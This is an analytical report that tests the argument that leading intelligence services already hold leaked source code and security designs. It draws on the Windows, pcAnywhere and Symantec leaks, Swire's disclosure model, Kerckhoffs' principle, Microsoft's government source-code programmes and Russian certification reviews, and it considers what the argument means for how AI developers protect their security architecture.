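# Whether top-tier attackers already know what a leak would reveal

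## The claim and what it is about

Software companies usually keep their source code secret, and organisations keep quiet about how they defend their networks. When some of this material leaks, commentators often argue that the strongest intelligence services already had it through licensing programmes, espionage or insiders, so the leak mainly helps weaker attackers. This argument matters for companies that develop advanced AI, because the design of their defences could also become public and their adversaries may include leading states.

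In an early example, Microsoft (2004) said it learned on 12 February 2004 that someone had put portions of the Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 source code on the internet. *Experts Ponder Fallout From Windows Code Theft* (Fisher, 2004) reported that hackers had apparently been passing the files around on file-sharing networks since early that week. A security researcher interviewed in *Microsoft Says Parts of Source Code Were Leaked* (Krebs, 2004) put the file at roughly 660 megabytes out of some 40 gigabytes, or under 2 per cent, while Microsoft's own figure, as given by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2004), was about 15 per cent. Microsoft denied that anyone had breached its network. People who examined the files found references to Mainsoft, a partner firm with access to Windows code since 1994.

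A month later Schneier listed the groups that might want the code: hackers looking for flaws, makers of compatible software, lawyers looking for evidence against Microsoft, and national intelligence organisations. He believed, but cited no source, that any intelligence organisation "worth its salt" that wanted a copy already had one. Microsoft had begun to show Windows code to governments, and Russell Coker (2004), a Linux developer replying on a security mailing list to Krebs's article, argued that if release of the code seriously threatened Windows users, the company should never have given it to the Chinese government.

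There was much the same exchange in September 2020, when code for Windows XP appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan. Windows Central's *Alleged Windows XP source code leaked, spread on 4chan* (2020) quoted the pseudonymous commentator SwiftOnSecurity, who pointed out that governments and university researchers had been able to read Windows code since 2001. The Hacker News (2020) found the leak unsurprising for the same reason. Palo Alto Networks' *Windows XP, Server 2003 Source Code Leak Leaves IoT, OT Devices Vulnerable* took the other side, arguing that the code might have circulated privately before, but the leak made it broadly available for the first time, so more hackers could search it for flaws.

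Other people played down the 2004 leak on different grounds. Howard Schmidt, a former head of security at Microsoft, told Krebs that the code was old and that Microsoft had probably long since fixed any flaws in it. Chris Wysopal of the security firm @Stake told Fisher that people were finding severe flaws in Windows anyway. Either could be right even if no intelligence service had ever seen the code. Schneier expected hackers to make only modest use of the leaked code, so he believed the part of the argument about intelligence services but doubted the part about weaker attackers.

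### The premises

Put together and written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Top-tier attackers can obtain such material, by licence, by theft or through insiders.
2. In the given case they have obtained it, completely and recently.
3. What they hold gives them everything that publication would give them.
4. Weaker attackers lack the material and can use it once it is public.

Conclusion: exposure mainly helps weaker attackers.

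5. The further step: an AI developer therefore loses little against its strongest adversaries when its security architecture becomes public.

In this report, a top-tier attacker is a leading state intelligence or cyber service running one of its highest-priority operations. Weaker attackers are all those below the leading state services, from lone amateurs to organised criminal groups. An organisation's security architecture is the design of its defences: what it protects, which controls it uses, how they are arranged, and who monitors them.

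Premise 1 is about what a service could do and premise 2 is about what it has done, but people easily confuse the two. Schneier's sentence reflects the difference by including the condition "that wants a copy", since a service may be able to steal a company's files but never have thought it worth the trouble. The words "completely and recently" in premise 2 also matter, because a service with a three-year-old copy of half the code would still learn something from a full, current one.

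Premise 3 is about use. Peter Swire, a law professor, built a general model of when publishing security information helps defenders, which partly depends on what attackers already know. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, restated Swire's condition as, roughly, that attackers already have enough of the relevant information that publicly disclosing a flaw helps them no further. This condition involves two quantities. Prior knowledge is what an attacker already has of the material before it becomes public. The added value of exposure is how much the publication itself raises the attacker's chance of success or lowers its costs. If premises 2 and 3 both hold in full, the added value for a top-tier attacker is zero. Shostack remarked that outsiders can hardly tell how well information flows among attackers underground, and Swire agreed in a reply that such quantities are often hard to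 estimate.

The conclusion is the comparative claim that weaker attackers gain more than strong ones, while step 5 is the absolute claim that "little" is lost to strong attackers. The comparison could be correct even if a top-tier attacker gained a good deal, so step 5 holds only if premises 2 and 3 are almost entirely true.

It also changes the subject from a product that a vendor sells to the defences around the vendor itself. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, began from a similar contrast, observing that nobody expects a military base to reveal where its booby traps are, whereas a software developer often has to reveal a great deal about its code before others will trust it. An AI developer's security architecture is more like a military base in this respect.

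### Five grades of attacker

RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, drew up a five-step scale that ranks attackers from weak to strong. The scale was made for a study of how to protect model weights, the learned parameters that hold an AI model's abilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it unchanged for the techniques and know-how behind such models. Each step, called an operational capacity (OC), describes the people, time and money behind one attack, and what the attackers have in place before they start.

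| Step and title | People, time and budget | Already in place | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access | An individual professional hacker |
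| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | A world-renowned criminal hacker group, or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence; a year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | A foreign intelligence agency on an ordinary assignment |
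| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art; years; up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | One of the handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND cautions that each category includes the capacities of all those below it, that the thresholds are points on a continuum, and that the titles are only intuitive examples. The full definitions take precedence over the titles.

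The scale grades operations, not organisations, which matters for premise 2. The top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The same service can therefore run an OC5 operation against one company, an OC4 operation against another, and none against a third. Premises 1 to 3 concern OC5, and premise 4 concerns roughly OC1 to OC3. The argument as people usually state it therefore does not cover OC4, the routine work of leading services.

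Insiders complicate premise 4. RAND places them at OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate. But a disgruntled engineer may know much of the security architecture from daily work, and so may not "lack the material."

### What a leak can contain

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write. A program called a compiler translates it into the compiled program, a file of machine instructions, which is normally all that customers receive. Someone who has the compiled program can still work out what it does by reverse engineering, which means reconstructing the logic from those instructions. DSOGaming's report on the Windows XP leak noted that people could always look for bugs in Windows this way, but that the source makes the inner workings much easier to see. A reader who analysed compiled programs for a living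 went further in a comment under Schneier's *Stealing Source Code* (2012), saying that the source reveals no flaw that the compiled program would not, and only somewhat increases the number of people competent to find it. The comment is a short version of premise 4 and part of premise 3. The usual case for secrecy also rests on the extra effort that reverse engineering takes. The Register's *Microsoft's Shared-Source defeats Trustworthy Computing* said that closed code slows the development of exploits, the methods or programs that turn a flaw into an actual attack.

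Attackers most want zero-days, which are flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to respond. Because there is no fix to install, a zero-day can work even against people who keep their software up to date.

Leaks contain different kinds of material, and the premises can be true of one kind and false of another. The Windows leaks were mostly product code. So was the leak of Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI developer Anthropic. WatchGuard's *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* attributed that leak to a file accidentally included in the public release. Product code commonly contains the programmers' comments as well. Infosec Institute's *pcAnywhere Leaked Source Code*, a review of code stolen from the security company Symantec, found comments on almost every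 line. It also found a second kind of material, design documents, which explain how the parts of the software fit together and what the designers meant them to do. Someone reading only the code would have to infer this.

An attacker who steals a list of unfixed flaws doesn't have to search for them. CyberScoop reported that state-backed intruders at the network-equipment maker F5 took details of undisclosed vulnerabilities along with source code. Comments in code can also reveal flaws, on a smaller scale. Another reader of Schneier's post, a software developer, noted that programmers often write down weaknesses they mean to deal with when time and money allow.

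Configuration records how particular machines are set up, such as which services run, which connections they accept, and which options are on. It describes one installation, whereas product code describes every copy of a program. Schneier (2016), in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, quoted an analyst who found server configuration scripts among files that apparently came from the US National Security Agency. The files also included finished exploits and five versions of one framework for planting software on other people's computers. A leak of a company's security architecture would consist largely of design documents and configuration.

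Secret material means keys, passwords and tokens (strings of characters that a system accepts as proof of permission). An attacker who has it can get in without first finding a flaw. Its owner can replace it, often within hours, while changing a whole design can take far longer. Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* treats private keys, passwords and safe combinations separately, as things not to disclose. Engineers who design a system as if the enemy knew everything about it also make an exception for keys. Leaks of other things can also contain secret material. The leaked Windows XP files included private keys such as the root certificate for NetMeeting, an old Microsoft conferencing program. Hackaday's *Is Windows XP Source Code Leak a Bad Thing* (2020) describes the risk as hard to judge because the software was so old.

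### Exposure and theft

Exposure means that anyone can read the material, whereas after a theft only the thief and anyone the thief shares it with can read it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group theft and leakage together as loss of confidentiality, which makes sense for a company deciding how to keep its material from getting out. The two need to be separated when asking who gains from a publication, because the argument depends on an earlier theft or licence having already given some attackers what the exposure later gives to everyone.

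One set of files went through both stages. In 2006 attackers took from Symantec's servers the source code of several Norton security products and of pcAnywhere, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Symantec did not tell the public at the time (ITPro, *Symantec: 2006 hack leaked source code*). It confirmed the theft only in January 2012, after a hacker calling himself YamaTough claimed to have the code, and then advised customers to disable pcAnywhere (Rashid, 2012, *Symantec Warns pcAnywhere Users to Disable Tool Due to Source Code Theft*). Talks followed over a payment of $50,000 to keep the code private. Engadget's *Hacker spites Symantec, puts pcAnywhere's source code out in the open* (2012) reports that neither side was negotiating seriously and that police were negotiating on Symantec's behalf. When the talks failed, the hacker posted the pcAnywhere code on The Pirate Bay,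 a file-sharing site (Dark Reading, *Hackers Post Symantec Source Code After Failed Extortion Attempt*).

For about six years, an unknown number of people had the pcAnywhere code while its users had no warning. The February 2012 posting gave the code to every other attacker and to independent researchers. By then Symantec had issued several patches. Anyone who had held the code since 2006 learned nothing new from the posting, and may have lost the use of some flaws when Symantec began repairing them after the theft became public.

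There is a middle state between the two. Shostack distinguished public, restricted and underground markets for security information, with members of the restricted market sharing under official control. The Windows files of 2004 passed through the underground before they reached open websites. A company whose material appears in public often cannot tell how long other people had been reading it.

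## Designing as if attackers know, and claiming that they do

Cryptographers long ago adopted the rule of designing a system as if the enemy already knew its design, because owners often cannot tell who has read it. The rule is just as sound for a system whose design no attacker has seen, so it is not evidence that any attacker has seen a particular design. Commentators who play down a leak sometimes mistake the rule for a description of what attackers know.

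### The rule and where it comes from

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, listed six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). Armies had begun to send many messages by telegraph, and the enemy could capture codebooks in the field. His second requirement was that a cipher system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He also required that correspondents be able to change the key at will. An army can send out new keys fairly easily, but replacing a cipher that every unit uses is slow and expensive.

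*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the idea from Kerckhoffs to the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote in a 1949 paper that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon's sentence works as an assumption for analysis, although it is worded like a statement of fact. A cipher that withstands an enemy who knows everything except the key also withstands any enemy who knows less.

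The computer scientist Steven Bellovin gave a more colourful version in 2009 in the RISKS Forum, a moderated digest about the dangers of computing. A former official at the National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, had told him that the standard assumption there was that "serial number 1 of any new device was ...". The account is second-hand, and the official is unnamed. It describes an assumption the centre used to judge designs, and neither the official nor Bellovin claimed that Moscow actually received each first unit.

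An agency can make this assumption and still keep its devices secret. Bellovin pointed out that Kerckhoffs recommended neither publishing everything nor hiding everything. He saw nothing wrong with secrecy as an extra obstacle, provided that the designers have assumed the enemy knows the system and nobody relies on the secrecy. He gave the example of the German Enigma cipher machine, which held up British codebreakers because they did not at first know how its keyboard connected to the rotors. In an earlier post, in RISKS Forum's *Risks Digest 25.65* (2009), he suspected that breaking a cipher is much harder without the algorithm, although people have managed it. Secrecy can therefore delay an enemy who knows less than the designers assumed, while the assumption still protects the agency if secrecy fails.

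The slogan "no security through obscurity" goes further than Kerckhoffs did. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* traces it to the narrower point that a cipher is poor if its strength depends on hiding the algorithm. Its writer, who also co-wrote the handbook *Practical Unix Security*, accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan through talks in 1990 and the handbook's first edition in 1991.

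### Microsoft's threat models

A threat model is a designer's description of who might attack a system, what they would know and what they could do. In December 2020 Microsoft disclosed that intruders, who it believed were working for a state, had used one internal account to view source code. The company said that it lets its own staff read code widely and does not rely on secrecy to protect its products. It said that "our threat models assume that attackers have knowledge of source code", and concluded that "viewing source code isn't tied to elevation of risk".

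The first of these statements does not support premise 2, the claim that top-tier attackers have already obtained the material. Microsoft's assumption covers every attacker, from a lone amateur to an intelligence service. If it were literally true, weaker attackers would have the code too, premise 4 would be false, and nobody would gain anything from a leak.

The conclusion about risk also requires that Microsoft's programmers have followed the rule everywhere. Many people work on a large product over many years, and some of them leave a key in the code or a comment about a weakness they never fixed. Someone reading the code gains most where a programmer broke the rule. Even without such lapses, the reader avoids having to reverse-engineer the product. Hall and colleagues, who argue against relying on secrecy, still call the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it "in a technical sense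 correct", because attackers must first work out how the system operates. Only a perfectly secure system would be equally safe whether or not it was hidden, and nobody knows how to build one.

Microsoft could believe its own statement and still not publish all its code, because a vendor may want to keep code from its competitors even if it thinks attackers would gain little from it. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Peter Swire separated the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition and treated the two as largely independent.

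### When secrecy is worth something

In an earlier model, Swire (2004) examined how far the rule extends beyond ciphers. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, he contrasted the slogan about obscurity with the military slogan "loose lips sink ships" and asked when each is right.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* starts from two effects of disclosure. Disclosure may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them how to repair the weakness and alerting more of them to it. Rating each effect as high or low produces four cases, which Swire named after the settings where he thought they were typical.

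| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military and intelligence |

Swire rated attackers as one group. The argument about leaks requires a separate rating for each kind of attacker, because it implies that the same disclosure belongs in the upper row for a leading intelligence service and the lower row for a criminal gang.

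Some disclosures help attackers more than others, and Swire illustrated why with a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in. One who gets past it will step around it on the way out, and can tell friends or post its location on the internet. Secrecy therefore protects best against a first attack, and protects less as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one and share more of what they learn. Swire used "uniqueness" to mean how closely an attack resembles a first attack.

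The defender can restore some of this uniqueness by digging several pits, or by filling in old ones and digging new ones at unpredictable times. Replacing the pits this way makes even a perfect map of last week's pits useless. A trespasser can, however, walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Repeated attacks reveal little about surveillance as long as the owner doesn't disclose what it records, so Swire expected secrecy to keep protecting surveillance after it had stopped protecting other defences.

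Mass-market software has almost no uniqueness. An attacker can buy a copy and test it thousands of times at home without setting off an alarm, and a method that works on that copy will usually work on others. Disclosure also helps the defence more here, because the software has many users and the vendor can't reach only the honest ones or order users to install a repair. In these conditions, Swire expected disclosure to do more good than harm.

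A single guarded site differs on nearly every point. An attacker can make few attempts, because guards may notice any of them and change the arrangements. The attacker may also learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. The people who need to know about the defences are identifiable and work under one command, so the owner can inform them privately. Publication adds little to the defence and may give an attacker information it could otherwise get only by taking risks. Fred Cohen, another contributor to the RISKS Forum, defended obscurity along these lines, asking how many readers would really tell him everything that people in their organisation knew about it.

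Microsoft's statement was about product code, so it applies to mass-market software. Applying it to an AI developer's security architecture would be a mistake, because conditions there are closer to those of the guarded site.

### The objections to Swire

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, attacked the article as soon as Swire announced it. Aitel (2004) called the comparison between physical and computer security simply wrong and thought such papers were harmful if they influenced the law. He asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and then whether Swire knew if anyone had stolen his chair. An attacker can copy a file without removing it, so its owner may not notice the theft as they would notice a missing chair. This makes premise 2 hard to test.

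Aitel also objected, on more technical grounds, that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack". To a researcher, attacking a program means analysing it for flaws, usually on a machine the researcher controls, which is different from attacking somebody's networked computer. Researchers using their own machines can try as many times as they like. Even a program that modifies itself when tampered with offers no protection, because they can always restore it to its original state. Aitel named web applications as one of the few exceptions, since they run on the owner's computers.

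Swire, who acknowledged that he had never written an exploit, replied that attackers sometimes lack continuous access, for instance when the software runs on someone else's system. He also thought Aitel had conceded the main point, because if attackers can run a program as often as they like, the number of attempts distinguishes computer security from the defence of a fort. Aitel denied conceding this, and said Swire had neither proved his uniqueness principle nor defined what makes secrecy "effective".

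They hardly disagree about mass-market software, where both expect secrecy to achieve little. Aitel's distinction is more useful for the guarded site. While the design is secret, an attacker has to learn about it on the live system, where a mistake may have serious consequences. Once the design is public, the attacker can build a copy and do much of the analysis on that. The final attack still has to work on the live system, which the defender may have changed in the meantime.

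Aitel also complained that nobody could test the theory. This is fair, since the model has no measured quantities, only the labels high and low. Shostack singled out L, Swire's term for how much attackers learn from each attempt, as harder to estimate than Swire had allowed. A defender who underestimates L will count on weeks of protection that do not exist. So the model can indicate which kinds of exposure are likely to be worse, but it cannot establish that a loss is "little", as step 5 of the argument requires.

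Another dispute was about how much attackers know before any disclosure. Swire compared the open-source view with the strong form of the efficient capital markets hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect all existing information, public or private. If attackers were that well informed, disclosing a flaw would tell them nothing new. Swire doubted that they were, because programmers had told him that finding new flaws takes skill and hard work. Aitel replied that most vulnerability researchers earned something between a petrol-station attendant's wage and a first-year lawyer's.

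In Shostack's version of the condition, attackers need only "sufficient" information. Swire replied that investors, by contrast, need the best available. He added that if Shostack was right, attackers are closer to knowing all they need, so there is less reason to withhold anything. This makes premise 3 easier to satisfy than it first appears, since an intelligence service with an old, partial copy of some code may already have enough for its purpose.

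### Having the code and finding the attack

Both sides of that dispute allow for an attacker who has the code but has not found the way in. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) argues that standard theory overlooks this case. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any workable attack that exists. Pavlovic calls this imaginary attacker an "omnipotent programmer".

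He restated Shannon's maxim in terms of game theory. In a game of imperfect information, a player knows what kind of opponent he faces but cannot see the opponent's cards. In a game of incomplete information, he does not know the kind of opponent either. Shannon's assumption turns codebreaking into a game of imperfect information, in which the attacker knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key.

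Real systems often give attackers more to work out. The makers of DVDs encrypted the films but had to put the key on every disc so that players could show them, so the protection depended on people not knowing where to look. Pavlovic thought a sophisticated attacker would have no trouble with this, but observed that most people are not sophisticated. The argument about leaks divides attackers in much the same way. The encryption was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds by trying the possibilities. Someone had published that attack before programmers broke the scheme by reverse engineering, but it had seemed too obscure for everyday use.

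Pavlovic proposed "logical complexity" as a measure of the effort an attack still takes when the code is fully visible. If a system S and an attack A are both written as programs, the logical distance D(S, A) is the running time of the fastest of the shortest programs that turn the text of S into the text of A. A system is logically secure if D(S, A) is large for every attack A. He imagined a system that nobody could break without in effect proving that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Its owner could publish the whole design and still use the system to protect a bank account.

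The definition is theoretical, and Pavlovic left much of its development to future work. It can't be used to calculate how long a real service would need to find a flaw in Windows. But it shows a weakness in premise 3. A service that has had the code for years may still have missed flaws in it, and once the code is published, other readers may find them and describe them in public. The service can then use their analysis, at least until the vendor repairs the flaws.

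Pavlovic also considered what defenders can learn about attackers. A defender has to cover every way into a system, because an attacker outside needs to find only one. Once inside, the attacker has to conceal every sign of his presence, since a single one is enough for the defender to detect him. A published account of how an organisation monitors its systems could therefore be especially damaging, because an intruder would learn from it which signs to conceal. Swire reached a similar view of hidden cameras by different reasoning.

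### Invited scrutiny and leaks

Security researchers also argue against secrecy on the grounds that openness gets flaws repaired. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding vulnerabilities makes them less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. If so, a leak might improve security. In the RISKS Forum exchange of 2009, Dick Mills doubted that this would hold if all closed software were suddenly opened, because he expected there to be too few benevolent hackers to find the bugs before malevolent ones did. Phil Colbourn replied that companies had already opened very large programs, including about 10 million lines of the Solaris operating system, and that many people would hurry to close any flaw that attackers exploited. Bellovin thought published source code was probably more secure, but only if enough competent, well-meaning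 people had a reason to examine it.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turned the case for openness into a mathematical model. Hackers choose which system to examine, and the first to find a flaw wins. Good hackers report what they find and bad ones exploit or sell it. Among the hackers examining a system, the chance that hacker *i* wins is

w(sᵢ) / Σⱼ w(sⱼ),

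where s is skill and w is a weight that rises with skill. Examining an open system costs nothing, while a closed one costs some amount k. A hacker pays k only if the expected reward is high enough. Bad hackers tend to value a flaw more, because selling or exploiting one usually brings in far more than reporting it, so they make up a larger share of those who examine closed systems. If β is the proportion of bad hackers overall, they win more than β of the total value won in closed systems and less than β of that won in open ones.

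Any closed system is also more likely than any open one to be broken first by a bad hacker, provided there are enough hackers and a further condition holds on how much more the bad ones value flaws. "Enough" need not mean very many. If many hackers each have a small chance of examining a system, and on average five do, the probability that nobody examines it is below 0.7 per cent.

Park and Park use "openness" to mean not only readable code but also documentation, promises not to sue honest researchers, and payment for reports. A company whose code has leaked may offer none of these last three. Honest researchers may also avoid stolen files for fear of legal trouble, which does not deter criminals. The leak would then mainly help bad hackers look for flaws. The model assumes that good and bad hackers face the same cost of looking, so its result cannot be applied directly to leaks.

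The model does give some support to the idea that leaks mainly help weaker attackers. An attacker who values a target highly will pay k while the system is closed, so the leak only saves it that expense. The leak changes the behaviour of attackers who would not have paid. This assumes that the strong attacker had already chosen the target. Premise 2 needs that assumption, and no design rule can establish it.

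Hall and colleagues apply lessons from computer security to AI, though their concern is transparency in general rather than protecting AI systems from attack. They want developers to state what their systems do not guarantee and to set up clear procedures for reporting flaws. They object that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the necessary research. They do not ask anyone to publish every detail, and they note that companies often keep a system's wider design secret while using cryptographic tools that have passed years of public testing.

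## Source code that governments read with the vendor's consent

Some governments have read commercial source code under agreements with the companies that wrote it. The commentators who played down the Windows leaks of 2004 and 2020 relied on such an agreement, which this report calls a source-code review programme. It proves that a government could read some of the code, but not that anyone read all of it or passed what they found to people who plan attacks.

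### Microsoft's Government Security Program

Microsoft (2003) announced its Government Security Program on 14 January 2003. The programme gave national governments free, controlled access to Windows source code, along with technical documentation, help from Microsoft's engineers and visits to its development facilities in Redmond. Microsoft named NATO and Atlas as signatories. Atlas, a Russian state centre that develops security systems, signed with the authority of Russia's government communications agency. Atlas's director, Boris Girichev, said that Russian authorities had been less willing to use Microsoft products because they could not see the source code. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003) reported that many observers thought Microsoft also wanted to slow the spread of open-source software among security-conscious agencies.

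China joined in February 2003, during a visit by Bill Gates. *Gates Lets China Peek Through Windows* (Berniker, 2003) reported that the China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC) had signed and would get partial access. The access covered Windows 2000, Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows CE.NET, a version for small devices. It did not cover Windows NT 4.0, and the 2004 leak included NT 4.0 code. Russell Coker's argument that the Chinese government had already seen the leaked code therefore applies at most to the Windows 2000 files.

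In 2010 Microsoft extended the Russian agreement to Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 R2, Office 2010 and the database program SQL Server. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Opens Windows for FSB* reported that Atlas and the Federal Security Service (FSB), one of Russia's intelligence services, could now share their conclusions about the code with other state bodies. This clause supports Premise 2, the claim that top-tier attackers already hold the material, more than the original signing does, because it let findings reach people who had not read the code themselves. Microsoft's president for Russia said that it had become important to update the list of covered products as new ones came out. The original agreement had covered only Windows XP and the Windows 2000 family, so a Russian service that relied on it alone would have fallen behind for several years.

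Microsoft's *Program Overview* now reports more than 40 member countries and international organisations, represented by over 70 agencies, so most of the world's governments are outside the programme. An agency must belong to a national government or a recognised international organisation, have authority to sign for it, and be able to protect confidential information. With Microsoft's approval, a member can sponsor other agencies in the same country and take responsibility for their compliance. Typical members work in information security, national defence, public safety or computer emergency response. Microsoft promised at the launch to let each government decide whether to disclose its membership, so outsiders cannot compile a complete list of readers.

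Officials do most of this reading through a web portal named Code Center Premium. Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* explains that they can browse, search and refer to the source code of Windows, Office, SQL Server, the document-sharing program SharePoint and the email server Exchange. Microsoft lists looking for vulnerabilities among the portal's uses. Agencies usually have to use the portal before they can visit a transparency centre, a secure site where, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*, they can inspect code in depth with advanced tools.

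The portal is read-only, and Microsoft selects the code it shows. A leak removes both restrictions. Someone with a private copy can run any analysis program on it, for as long as they like, on a machine Microsoft does not control. An official using the portal has to assume Microsoft can see which files he opens and what he searches for, which might reveal his service's interests. Even a member of the programme could therefore gain from a leak of code it may already read.

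### Whether China and Russia still have access

Microsoft opened a transparency centre in Beijing in 2016, its third worldwide (Fortune, 2016). In August 2025 a company spokesman, David Cuddy, said that its facilities in China had "long been retired" and that nobody had visited one since 2019 (Business Standard, *Microsoft limits Chinese firms' early access to cybersecurity flaw data*). Microsoft's programme overview still lists China among five centres, while another of its web pages gives the number as four. Cuddy was talking about the centres, and it remains unclear whether Chinese officials can still use the portal.

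The official reason for Chinese access has weakened. Prior (2026), in *Beijing Fast-Tracks Windows Removal From Government Systems, Adding Fresh Pressure On Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT)*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, had told some state-linked organisations to uninstall a version of Windows 10. A joint venture between Microsoft and a state-owned electronics group had made that version for the Chinese government. According to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*, Microsoft says that Beijing has not accepted any foreign operating system as compliant with its 2017 purchasing guidelines. If the Chinese government stops using Windows, it will no longer need to check it for hidden spying tools, but its intelligence services will still have foreign Windows users to attack.

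Russian access is just as uncertain. Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia soon after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024), but a halt to sales does not necessarily end a source code agreement. If either country did lose access, its experts would still remember the older code, much of which large programs keep from version to version, but they would know less of the program as new code was added.

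Microsoft has imposed clearer limits on another kind of lawful access. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can protect their customers sooner. At least a dozen Chinese companies belong to it, and they used to receive this information at least 24 hours before Microsoft released the repairs. Since 2021 Chinese law has required anyone who finds a flaw to report it to a government ministry within 48 hours. Business Standard lists three occasions for suspicion:

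- In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of disclosing information about a serious Windows flaw in breach of its agreement.
- In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of Exchange flaws before a worldwide hacking campaign.
- In 2025 it investigated whether a leak from the programme had preceded attacks on SharePoint that affected more than 400 government agencies and companies.

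Cuddy would not discuss the findings of the last investigation and said there were "multiple working theories". Microsoft nevertheless stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries with such reporting laws. Those members now get a general written description of each flaw when Microsoft releases the patch.

### CNITSEC and the leaked cable

Two pieces of evidence connect China's reading of Windows code with attackers. The first is a 2017 finding by the security company Recorded Future that CNITSEC is an office of the Ministry of State Security. Horizon Advisory's *Microsoft in China*, a consultancy report highly critical of Microsoft, cites this finding. If it is right, Microsoft gave an intelligence service direct access to part of its code, and premise 2 holds for that part. That would not establish how the service used the access. Recorded Future wrote only that the ministry's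 position would "possibly" let it identify flaws in foreign technology. Horizon Advisory called it very likely that access to the code helps Chinese services carry out attacks, but cited no case.

The second is a US diplomatic cable from June 2009, which WikiLeaks published in 2010. The Register (2010) quoted its claim that CNITSEC had recruited hackers for state-funded research on attacking networks. The cable also described Topsec, a security company that had grown out of CNITSEC and gained access to Windows code under the 2003 agreement. From June 2002 to March 2003, Topsec employed Lin Yong, who ran the Honker Union of China, a well-known hacker group. Redmond Channel Partner's *China Hacks Described in Secret U.S. Cables* (2010) summarised the concern more cautiously, saying that Topsec "may have" a direct connection to government-sponsored hacking.

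The cable makes it plausible that Chinese attackers had access to Windows code, but it is weak evidence that they used it. The full document, in the US State Department's *US embassy cables* (2009), is a daily security digest that passes on reports from many sources, including some reports its compilers said they could not corroborate. It links people who read code to people who attacked networks, but doesn't trace any particular flaw or attack to Windows source code. The dates also weaken the most striking detail. CNITSEC signed with Microsoft at the end of February 2003 and Lin Yong left Topsec in March, so he could have had only a few weeks with the code there.

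### Russian certification reviews

Russia also obtains access by requiring a source-code review before many security products, such as firewalls and antivirus programs, can be sold there. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) cites records from the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a Russian defence agency, which reviewed code for 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013 and then carried out 28 reviews in three years. The FSB also demanded reviews. Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and McAfee had all agreed to source-code reviews.

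Companies limited what the reviewers could do. The reviews usually took place in "clean rooms", secure facilities where nobody could copy or alter the code. SAP used its own site in Germany, and McAfee used one in the United States. Cisco said it sometimes let regulators inspect small parts of its code, after checking the code for flaws the review might expose.

The case that attracted the most attention involved ArcSight, an HPE program that collects activity records from computers across a network and alerts analysts to suspicious patterns. The American military relied on it heavily, including on a network for classified information. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that a Russian company, Echelon, had reviewed ArcSight's source code for FSTEC in 2016. Echelon also served as an official testing laboratory for the FSB. HPE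 had not told the Pentagon agency that runs the military's networks about the review, and the contracts did not specifically require HPE to do so.

Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said he had to report any vulnerability his team found to the Russian government, but did so only after alerting the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC confirmed that laboratories inform the developer first and then send a report to a government database. If they follow this order, the vendor has a chance to fix the flaw before the state learns of it. But customers who are slow to install the fix remain exposed, and the vendor cannot check that the reviewers reported everything they noticed.

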